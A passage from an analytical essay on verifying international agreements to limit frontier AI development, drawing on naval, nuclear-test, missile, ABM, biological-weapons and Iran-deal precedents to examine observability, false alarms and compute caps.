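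Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that relies on the threat of sabotage, so it is especially important to them that rivals can see enough. They write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Rivals would learn what happens inside through espionage, which they also consider fairly easy. They say that one unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would be enough at most companies.

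AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on the deterrence proposal, doubts that states could observe one another well enough. It argues that compute, chips and data centres are poor guides to progress from new algorithms, and that a breakthrough might arrive faster than analysts could recognise it. Research is also spread across many companies and locations, which strains intelligence services. Spying could itself provoke a crisis, since an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

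According to the commentary, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to respond to a real danger. The commentary also says that Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although they reveal more through the models they release.

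Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a large undeclared data centre would be difficult to hide for long, as Horinger shows. They are also right that a well-placed spy could learn about a change of use that no satellite can see. But nobody outside the intelligence services knows how good their access is, and a government that wants to reassure its rival cannot count on the rival's spies to do it. If the spies find no secret project, their superiors may conclude that it is well hidden, as American agencies did over Iraq.

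Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states need to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, and suggest inspections to do so. In doing so, they concede much of the critics' point, because an inspection needs the other side's consent.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that the United States improve its intelligence on Chinese technology without waiting for China's consent. American agencies would create a joint organisation to collect information on regulators, company executives, leading researchers, computer systems and chip makers. Analysts from different agencies would share the raw intelligence and warn political leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. The agencies would also hire specialists from private companies and develop their own means of monitoring foreign compute.

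Such an organisation could notice combinations of signs that agencies working separately would miss, such as a large chip rental shortly after a company reassigns its best engineers. It would also make Chinese companies more secretive, and Beijing could not easily tell whether the aim was to verify restraint or to prepare sabotage. The plan would give Washington better information but would not reassure Beijing about the United States.

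### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American systems and used much less infrastructure. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many American developers. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, concluded that US intelligence had apparently not gone beyond initial research and had given no warning.

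That conclusion rests on what officials said in public, so they may have had a warning and ignored it. Either way, satellite images of new data centres would have helped little, because much of the improvement came from better methods. Many of those methods were not secret. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, released shortly before R1, five came from DeepSeek itself, and he found them in published papers. Anyone who had read the papers closely could have seen that the company was good at getting more from its chips, though not exactly what it would release or when.

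### Which accelerations would show, and how late

The delay before outsiders notice an acceleration depends mostly on what causes it.

| Source of the acceleration | First sign outsiders might see | When | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Land clearing, cooling equipment, chip orders | A year or more before use | Expansion of ordinary cloud services |
| Existing chips moved to research | Worse service or higher prices, if customers lose capacity | Weeks to months after the move, or never | A popular product or a construction delay |
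| Better research agents on the same chips | Unexpectedly capable models | On release or use, possibly months later | A company catching up after a slow period |
| Computing rented abroad | The provider's customer records | At once if the provider reports them, otherwise perhaps on release | Ordinary commercial demand |
| Distillation or theft | Unusual queries or a breach in the victim's records | Days to months, or never | Independent discovery of a similar method |

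Recent experience suggests that even friendly observers can take a long time to agree on whether progress has sped up. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Yet in August 2026, the Institute for Progress reported that Anthropic's own tests suggested faster growth, while Epoch AI's independent tests still showed no recent speedup. The results differ partly because Epoch AI was measuring the whole field. Still, ten months had passed, and a foreign intelligence agency would have had no easier task than these American organisations, which could freely use the public models.

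A government that treated each unusually large data centre project as a bid for dominance would often raise false alarms, because AI companies are always building bigger ones. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a dangerous acceleration begins in one quarter out of 50. A warning sign appears in 80% of those quarters, but also in 10% of ordinary ones. When the sign appears, the probability of a real acceleration is

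(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.14

About six out of seven alarms would be false. In the earlier two-period example, a state that expected little harm from war preferred to fight only when it thought a dangerous rise was more than 60% likely, so a 14% chance would not justify an attack. But a frightened government might not do the calculation, or might start from a much higher estimate of the danger.

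The absence of the sign would be reassuring, because it would lower the probability from 2% to about 0.5%. But this works only for signs that a real acceleration would usually produce. Satellite images would not show a company moving existing chips to research without disturbing its customers, so seeing nothing unusual in them would leave the probability at 2%. To show that its chips are still serving customers, a state would have to provide evidence from inside the data centre.

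## Treaties that limited weapon improvement through visible tests and features

A state that will not let a rival inside its data centres could offer to limit something the rival can already see. Several twentieth-century arms control treaties did this. A rule about how good a weapon may become, called a qualitative limit, is hard to check directly because a new design may exist only in drawings and calculations. Negotiators therefore looked for something that engineers needed to build a better weapon and that outsiders could observe or measure, such as a hull, an explosion or a missile flight.

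### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop competing over capital ships, mainly battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allowed 525,000 tons of these ships each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited their quality by banning capital ships over 35,000 tons or with guns above 16 inches in calibre. Apart from two British ships and some allowances for France and Italy, the parties could not start a new capital ship before November 1931, and a 1930 treaty extended this building holiday to 1936.

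Japan accepted a fleet three fifths the size of the American one. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return. The three Pacific powers also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their islands.

The treaty required each state to report when it laid a new ship's keel and when it finished the ship, along with the ship's tonnage, length, width and draught (depth below the waterline). It gave nobody a right to inspect a ship, but a state could hardly have kept an extra battleship secret, because building one takes years in a large shipyard.

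Tonnage was harder to check. Suppose a ship is 700 feet long, 100 feet wide and 30 feet deep in the water, so its underwater hull fits in a box of 2.1 million cubic feet. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet. If the hull fills 60% of the box, the ship weighs 36,000 tons and breaks the limit, but if it fills 57%, the ship weighs 34,200 tons and is legal. An outsider would also have had to subtract the weight of the fuel, which the treaty did not count toward tonnage. Some states did cheat on tonnage. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, built around 1930, exceeded their limit by more than a tenth.

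Designers also turned to the types of ship that were restricted less. The treaty limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Navies responded by building cruisers to both limits. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, names the *Pensacola* as the first American "treaty cruiser".

The treaty also favored aircraft carriers. It counted existing carriers as experimental, so states could replace them at any age, and it let each state convert two unfinished capital ships into large carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

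The Washington treaty limited the guns on carriers so that nobody could build a battleship with a flight deck and call it a carrier. It also barred most changes to the guns and side armour of old battleships, and allowed no more than 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines. But its definition of a carrier left out ships of 10,000 tons or less, so the 1930 agreement, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, added rules for those. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the Washington treaty ended two years later.

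The treaty limited the growth of battleships for more than a decade but did much less to limit naval power, because a navy could become more dangerous without bigger battleships.

### Limits on nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons depend more heavily on testing. Designers can't be confident that a fundamentally new warhead will work until they explode one, and seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

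In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both had conducted many larger tests in the previous decade, according to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a US government account from 1976. A companion treaty applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Without it, a state could have relabelled a weapon test as an excavation project. Neither country ratified the treaties for years, but the Federation of American Scientists records that each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit anyway.

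The two sides then argued about whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Seismologists estimate yield from the magnitude of the seismic waves, using a relationship that is roughly

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the rock at the test site. If analysts set a too low by 0.3, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looks like an illegal one of about 380.

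The treaty allowed for uncertainty by making provision for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. That did not satisfy the Senate, where arguments over Soviet cheating held up the treaty during the Reagan administration, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, comparing seismic readings with hydrodynamic measurements, which track the shock wave through the ground close to the explosion. The Arms Control Center credits these joint experiments with bringing about ratification in 1990. Remote monitoring had already detected the tests, but the two governments needed access to each other's sites to agree on how large the explosions were.

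The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further by prohibiting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" in its first article (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). States had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the preceding fifty years. Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation that monitors the ban, says they have announced fewer than a dozen since (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). The last was a North Korean test in 2017.

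The CTBTO's network has more than 300 stations, which detect seismic waves and sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive material. It can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026).

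### How warheads can improve without explosions

The ban covers explosions, so it doesn't restrict laboratory experiments or computer simulations. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty take it to prohibit any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. They use what they learn about the metal's behaviour under extreme pressure to improve computer simulations of a full explosion, and they also check those simulations against data from old tests.

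The United States spends heavily on keeping warheads safe and reliable without testing. Its 2016 budget request for weapons activities, which included this programme, was $8.8 billion (Congressional Research Service, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2015). Engineers can also put proven nuclear components into updated weapons. In September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced that a plant in Tennessee had finished making a nuclear component for the B61-13, a new version of a bomb that entered service in the 1960s.

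A state can therefore modernise its arsenal under the test ban, but relying on a radically new, untested warhead would be much riskier. The ban also restrains the United States less than other countries, because it conducted more than half of all nuclear tests and so has the most data for checking its simulations. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up. A leading state may like a test ban because it preserves this advantage, which is also why a less experienced rival may dislike it.

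### The test ban in 2026

The treaty still has no legal force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. Support is otherwise almost universal. By October 2026, 188 states had signed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty. In February, 178 had ratified, and CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* reports one more since. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

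That gap became important in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events there, 12 seconds apart. Floyd (2026) said that both were far below 500 tonnes and that these data alone could not establish the cause. China's ambassador denied the accusation (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

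American officials think China muffled the explosion by "decoupling" it. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, which carries the shock to distant sensors. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large chamber, so a much weaker shock reaches the rock. On 30 September, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its methods for detecting such tests (NNSA, 2026).

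The argument puts the moratorium at risk even though no state has announced a test for nine years. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites to show that they are complying. An American push for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites may be a move in that direction (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

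No instrument can verify a ban on all nuclear explosions down to zero yield. The present dispute concerns events too small for the monitoring network to identify. But full-size tests, which matter most for developing new warheads, would still be very hard to hide.

### SALT II and the one new missile

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in June 1979. The treaty was meant to restrain missile design by regulating flight tests. It allowed each country to test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which had to be a light one.

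The treaty defined a missile as a new type if it differed from every ICBM flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in its use of solid or liquid fuel. A difference of more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight also made it a new type. Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads and the equipment that releases and protects them.

Engineers could adjust the one permitted new missile during its early flights. After the 25th launch, or the last one before deployment if that came sooner, its dimensions and weights could not change by more than 5%. Each country also had to notify the other of the first launch and of the launch after which the 5% limit applied.

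The negotiators anticipated that a country could cheat in a test by practising the aiming and release of ten warheads with a missile that carried only four. The treaty therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres in a flight, whether or not each one released a warhead.

During a test flight, a missile radios engineering data, called telemetry, to the ground, and the other side's intelligence services intercept it. SALT II allowed each country to encrypt its telemetry except where this "impedes verification of compliance", but it did not list the data that had to stay readable. A country that complained about missing data risked revealing what it could normally intercept.

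SALT II never came into force. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it in January 1980, shortly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still kept broadly to its limits for several years. The Soviet Union named the SS-24, as the West called it, as the one new type of missile the treaty allowed it. It then tested another, the SS-25, and described it as a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 an illegal second new type because its throw-weight was far more than 5% above the SS-13's. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13. Soviet encryption made the dispute harder to settle, and in 1986 the United States stopped observing the treaty.

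Checking compliance with a 5% rule requires accurate measurements of both the old missile and the new one. If analysts estimate the old missile's throw-weight at 600 kilograms, give or take 10%, and know that its successor's is exactly 640 kilograms, the new throw-weight could be anywhere from 3% below the old one to 19% above it.

The definition also left out accuracy. A standard measure of a warhead's ability to destroy a protected target, such as a missile silo, is yield^(2/3) divided by the square of the typical miss distance. By this measure, halving the miss distance is worth as much as an eightfold increase in yield. Better guidance could therefore make a missile far more dangerous without making it count as a new type.

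### Why some of these limits held

These limits worked best when improving a weapon required a step that outsiders could detect and that happened rarely enough for analysts to study each case. Biological weapons have no such step, because a laboratory can develop them almost unnoticed.

A treaty is also easier to verify if developers have to repeat the event it limits. If each secret test has a 20% chance of discovery, a state that needs only one will probably avoid detection. If it needs ten, and the chances are independent, a rival has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of discovering at least one.

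The table applies the same questions to two possible bottlenecks in AI research.

| Event | Can developers make large improvements without it? | Can outsiders detect it? | Is it rare enough to examine each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a battleship | No for battleships, yes for naval power as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| Exploding a nuclear device | Only within limits, using simulations and proven parts | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | Yes |
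| Flight-testing an ICBM | Hardly, for a new missile | Yes, though encryption can hide details | Yes |
| Running a very large AI training run | Probably, but nobody knows how far | They can see the data centre but not the run | Yes, if the threshold is high |
| Releasing a model to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Large training runs as a bottleneck

Very large training runs are suited to treaty limits in some ways. A run can occupy an enormous number of chips for three months or more, and only a few organisations can afford one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale, a state that gave up such runs would lose a good deal of progress.

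But large runs are much less necessary for AI progress than nuclear tests are for improving nuclear weapons, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed only a small cluster of chips. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose half of all gains in algorithmic efficiency, counted in doublings, depend on large runs. Banning those runs would then cut progress from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold. If automated research had raised the pace to thirtyfold a year, the same ban would still leave it at about 5.5-fold, faster than today's rate without a ban.

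A ceiling on the size of runs would also weaken as algorithms improved. There was a limit to how much a 35,000-ton battleship could improve, but if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, after three years a run at the ceiling would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing. Governments could lower the ceiling to compensate, but a ceiling of 100,000 chips for three months would have to fall to about 400 chips for the same period within five years. Satellites could not detect a run that small, so, as with the test ban, the most important disputes would be about activity too small for outsiders to detect.

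Negotiators would also need to define what counts as a new training run. Otherwise, a company could stop just short of the ceiling and later resume training the same model. The Soviet Union raised a similar problem of definition when it presented the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13. A missile's length and weight barely change between flights, but any further training can alter millions of a model's internal numbers, and a small alteration may matter more than a large one. There is therefore no obvious quantity to which a 5% rule could apply. The treaty would have to count all the compute used on a model and its predecessors, which requires company records.

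Researchers can also learn to replace some large runs with small experiments, much as weapons scientists replace tests with simulations. Nuclear simulations still depend heavily on a fixed stock of old test data, but AI researchers can check their predictions against every new model they train. A limit on large runs that works well in its first year might therefore do little to slow research by its fourth.

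### Public releases as a bottleneck

Releases are easy to see, and a rival can test a model on the day it appears. But unlike a weapon designer, who needs a test explosion to know whether a weapon works, an AI company can find out whether a model works by deploying it internally, without releasing it.

Releases are more useful as a source of information than as something to restrict, and limiting them might even make rivals more nervous. If a company could release only one new model a year, it could keep improving its internal systems while foreign governments saw less of its progress.

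States could try to create a better bottleneck by agreement. SALT II did something similar by requiring certain aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences" showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's job. Governments could likewise require large training runs to take place only at registered data centres, with equipment that outsiders could recognise. A large run anywhere else would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. This would make large runs easier to police but leave small experiments unrestricted.

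## Treaties that tried to limit research and development itself

A rival that fears what small experiments might discover would want limits on those experiments too. Three agreements tried to limit research or development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned developing certain missile defences, and the Biological Weapons Convention of the same year banned developing a whole class of weapons. The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 restricted experiments on better machines for enriching uranium, which makes it the closest precedent for an agreement about how fast a state could advance in the future.

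### Where the ABM Treaty drew the line

A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves largely undefended. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country two defended areas, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one, with at most 100 interceptors. In Article V they promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could still develop fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges.

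The treaty does not mention research, so the negotiators had to decide where research ended and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in July 1972 that the ban applied once a device left the laboratory for field testing, and that the Soviet delegation agreed. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, quotes his reasoning, an important part of which was that laboratory tests would be hard to verify with satellites and other remote monitoring. The negotiators therefore set the limit at the stage when the other side could observe the work, even if the danger began at a different stage.

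In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large research programme on missile defences, some of them in space. The Pentagon planned 15 major experiments and maintained that all of them were legal under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It classed several of the devices as parts or "adjuncts" rather than the "components" of a defence system that the treaty covered. Critics replied that, by this logic, none of the four kinds of radar in Nike-Zeus, an early American system, would have counted as a component, because each was an adjunct to the others.

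Other devices were legal because engineers had deliberately limited their abilities. One planned satellite would detect missile launches but would not process the data in real time, so it could not be part of a working defence. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a few extra electronic parts or a changed setting might remove such a restriction. The Soviet Union would have had to judge from a distance whether an American device lacked an ability or had it switched off. Foreign governments would face the same problem if an AI company restricted its research agents to comply with an agreement, and the company could lift the restriction much faster than anyone could rebuild a satellite.

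### The dispute over the broad interpretation

In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, revealed on television that the administration had reinterpreted the treaty. Government lawyers had concluded that Article V did not stop either country from developing and testing defences based on new physical principles, such as lasers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986), they relied partly on Article II, which defines a missile defence in terms of 1972 technology. They also argued that the Soviet Union had refused an American proposal to ban exotic weapons.

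The treaty's text supports the older, narrow reading fairly well. Article II describes a defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and the word "currently" suggests that the drafters expected other kinds later. Senator Sam Nunn also favoured the narrow reading, based on what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the broad reading in a 1987 study for Congress but conceded that some of those officials had implied the narrow one. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that both countries had followed the narrow reading in practice for 15 years. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond it.

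Reinterpretation had a diplomatic cost too. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, when the treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward. Moscow said that the radar tracked objects in space, and one agreed statement, read by itself, exempted such radars. An internal American memorandum in the State Department's published records warned that Washington would weaken its own complaint if it started reading single sentences in isolation. (Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation.)

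### The Soviet proposal to ban research

The Soviet Union tried to move the line in the other direction by proposing in March 1985 to ban the development of space weapons, "including scientific research", according to *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities*, a secret CIA paper from 1986. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already acknowledged how hard it would be to verify what people wrote inside a laboratory. Mikhail Gorbachev said the ban would cover only projects under military contract that had reached the stage of models and outdoor tests, which satellites could see, and would exempt fundamental science. He also argued, with good reason, for stopping work early because nobody would care about the later stages if the first one produced no results.

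Washington offered "open labs", in which each country could look at the other's research on space weapons. Gorbachev would accept inspections only to verify a ban. By the middle of 1986 his negotiators had dropped the words "scientific research", and the CIA thought the Soviets had realised that banning science had little political appeal in the West. The Soviets now proposed to ban the construction of mock-ups and test models of space-based defences, indoors or out, and to allow inspectors into the relevant laboratories.

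This apparently neutral compromise would have affected the two countries differently. Soviet engineers built mock-ups after their government had approved a weapon for full-scale development, whereas American engineers often built them before choosing a design. The rule would therefore have stopped American projects at an earlier stage. It would also have left both countries free to pursue advanced ground-based defences, an area of relative Soviet strength. Negotiators on AI could easily run into a similar problem. If one country's companies tested new methods in a few large experiments and the other's in thousands of small ones, a limit on the size of experiments would restrict only the first country.

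In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons at their summit in Reykjavik. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

The ABM Treaty, which outlasted the Soviet Union, allowed either country to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002 and a few days later broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence test site, which the treaty had banned. It could move quickly partly because the treaty had allowed laboratory research throughout its thirty years.

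### What the Biological Weapons Convention left out

The Biological Weapons Convention bans much more. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or weapons designed to deliver them. Whether a laboratory can legally hold anthrax therefore depends on why it has it.

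Britain wanted to go further, and its draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons. An earlier British paper wanted outsiders to be able to investigate suspicious research. American and Soviet diplomats took the word "research" out. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, explains in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that a ban on research would have been hard to apply because scientists may need to study how a weapon would work to protect people against it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 but still allowed research into their "offensive aspects" where its defences required it.

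In 1970, Leitenberg looked for a way to tell offensive research from defensive research. He concluded that an expert could perhaps do it, but mostly by knowing or suspecting what the whole national programme was for. He admits that this is circular, because an inspector would need to know the answer before starting. A rival looking at AI research might have even less to go on, since an experiment that makes a model better at programming could serve a software business and a military cyber unit equally well.

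The convention has no system of verification. In an introductory note published by the United Nations, the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) contrasts the convention with other treaties of the period, which relied on inspectors or at least on satellites. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

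### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ratified the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, finds that the Soviet Union set up most of the offending institutes after 1972–1975, by which time the United States had destroyed its own stocks and production facility. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violations every year from 1984 but could not prove them.

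Declarations did little to help. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange information about their laboratories as a confidence-building measure, and in October 1987 the Soviet Union listed five under its Ministry of Defence. A network of weapons laboratories under nominally civilian agencies came to light in 1989, when the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Gorbachev denied everything. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention, which greatly understated a programme that had produced and stockpiled weapons.

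Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits that September. Western visitors toured some of the nominally civilian institutes and found a large infrastructure with no commercial purpose. By May 1996 they had still not seen the military laboratories, and two more defectors had reported that illegal work was continuing.

Inspectors might have recognised such places if they had been allowed inside. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes an American intelligence checklist from 1993 that compares a weapons facility with an ordinary commercial one on 40 points, including air pressure, waste treatment and the location of refrigerated bunkers. Leitenberg thinks it distinguishes them reasonably well, though it can be used to identify only facilities, not ideas.

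Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification protocol, and they are still discussing the subject. A working group on strengthening the convention finished its ninth session on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Risky Business* lists compliance and verification among the seven areas on which the group should make recommendations to a review conference in 2027.

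### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. To get more warning, they wanted to lengthen this breakout time to about a year for at least ten years.

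Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. Starting from natural uranium, the breakout time is roughly

T = W / (N × s)

where W is the enrichment work needed for one bomb, N is the number of centrifuges, and s is the work each one does in a year. W is about 5,000 of the standard units. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which manage about one unit a year each, so T comes to about a year. Iran could save time by starting with partly enriched uranium, so the agreement also capped its stock at 300 kilograms.

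If Iran replaced those centrifuges with an advanced model that does six times as much work, the breakout time would fall to two months, although an inspector would count the same number of machines. Limits on the number of centrifuges (N) therefore did little without limits on the work each could do (s), just as a chip count does little without some limit on algorithmic efficiency.

So the agreement restricted experiments. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced centrifuge models with uranium, mostly as single machines or in small groups. It had to wait eight and a half years before testing the two best models in groups of up to 30. It also had to run its experiments without accumulating enriched uranium, so that it could not use them for production.

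### What inspectors in Iran could see

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to monitor Iran's centrifuge rotors for 20 years. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, the tube that spins inside it, and rotors are hard to make. Iran had to declare all its rotors and the equipment that produced them, and the inspectors could count and number the rotors and keep the equipment under continuous surveillance. If nobody diverted any rotors, Iran could not fill a secret plant with new centrifuges.

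The inspectors had no comparable way to monitor knowledge. Engineers could learn from every permitted test, and they could design a better centrifuge on a computer without making a rotor. The agreement did ban using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. But that section did not commit Iran to make declarations or grant access, and the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said in 2017 that his agency had limited tools in that area. Of the provisions in the three agreements, this ban looks most like a rule about AI research, and it was among the hardest to check.

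### How the Iran agreement ended

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was implementing its commitments. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps its promise partly because it expects a reward, and Iran had lost most of its reward. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

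In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about rotor production, so even with the cameras back, inspectors would not have known how many rotors Iran had made in the meantime. Iran was also installing advanced centrifuges and learning to run them at scale. Britain, France and Germany complained that this knowledge was irreversible. A new agreement could have removed the machines, but the engineers would still have known how to build and operate them.

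By July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. UN sanctions returned in September, and in October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the agreement's restrictions.

The agreement worked as intended for about three and a half years. Even when it failed, Iran's breakout time shrank over several years, in steps that other governments could largely follow. But the limits on research ended with the agreement, and Iran kept everything its engineers had learned.

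| Agreement | What it limited | Who could check | What happened when trust failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Field testing and deployment of certain missile defences | Each side, by remote monitoring, with a joint commission for complaints | The parties argued over the text for years, and the United States later withdrew legally |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development and possession of agents without a peaceful justification | Nobody had a right to inspect | Defectors exposed a huge secret programme, and later visits did not reach the military laboratories |
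| Iran agreement | Number of centrifuges, tests of better ones, and stocks of enriched uranium | International inspectors, with continuous monitoring of key equipment | The United States left, then Iran exceeded the limits and cut back monitoring |

### How the precedents could help with AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) draws on treaties including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention to plan how an AI agreement might end. Finke considers the ABM Treaty similar to a limit on AI because two rivals restricted both existing and future technology and gave up a possible military advantage. His example agreement would cap the compute used to train a model. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out when states could safely relax it, and a state could leave the agreement early with four months' notice.

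Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. He worries about a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. But a member that wanted to leave might already have its chips and research agents in place, and would not need to build anything. In the earlier illustration of two states with identical chips, the faster state had about twice the slower one's effective compute after four months. A notice period should therefore depend on how fast research could go as well as how long construction takes.

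The Iran agreement offers a better method for choosing such numbers. Its negotiators decided how much warning they needed, then worked out how many centrifuges, how much enriched uranium and which experiments to allow. Governments could do the same for AI if they could agree on what capability they feared and how quickly each permitted activity might lead to it. The agreement also shows that a state can accept intrusive monitoring of an industry it insists is civilian, at least when it gets something valuable in return.

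Smith's line between research and development might also apply to AI. An agreement could allow small experiments and treat research above a certain scale as development, because a data centre's records could show the scale without revealing the idea being tested. But as Finke accepts, better data and algorithms would keep improving AI even under a cap on training compute.

### How the precedents could mislead

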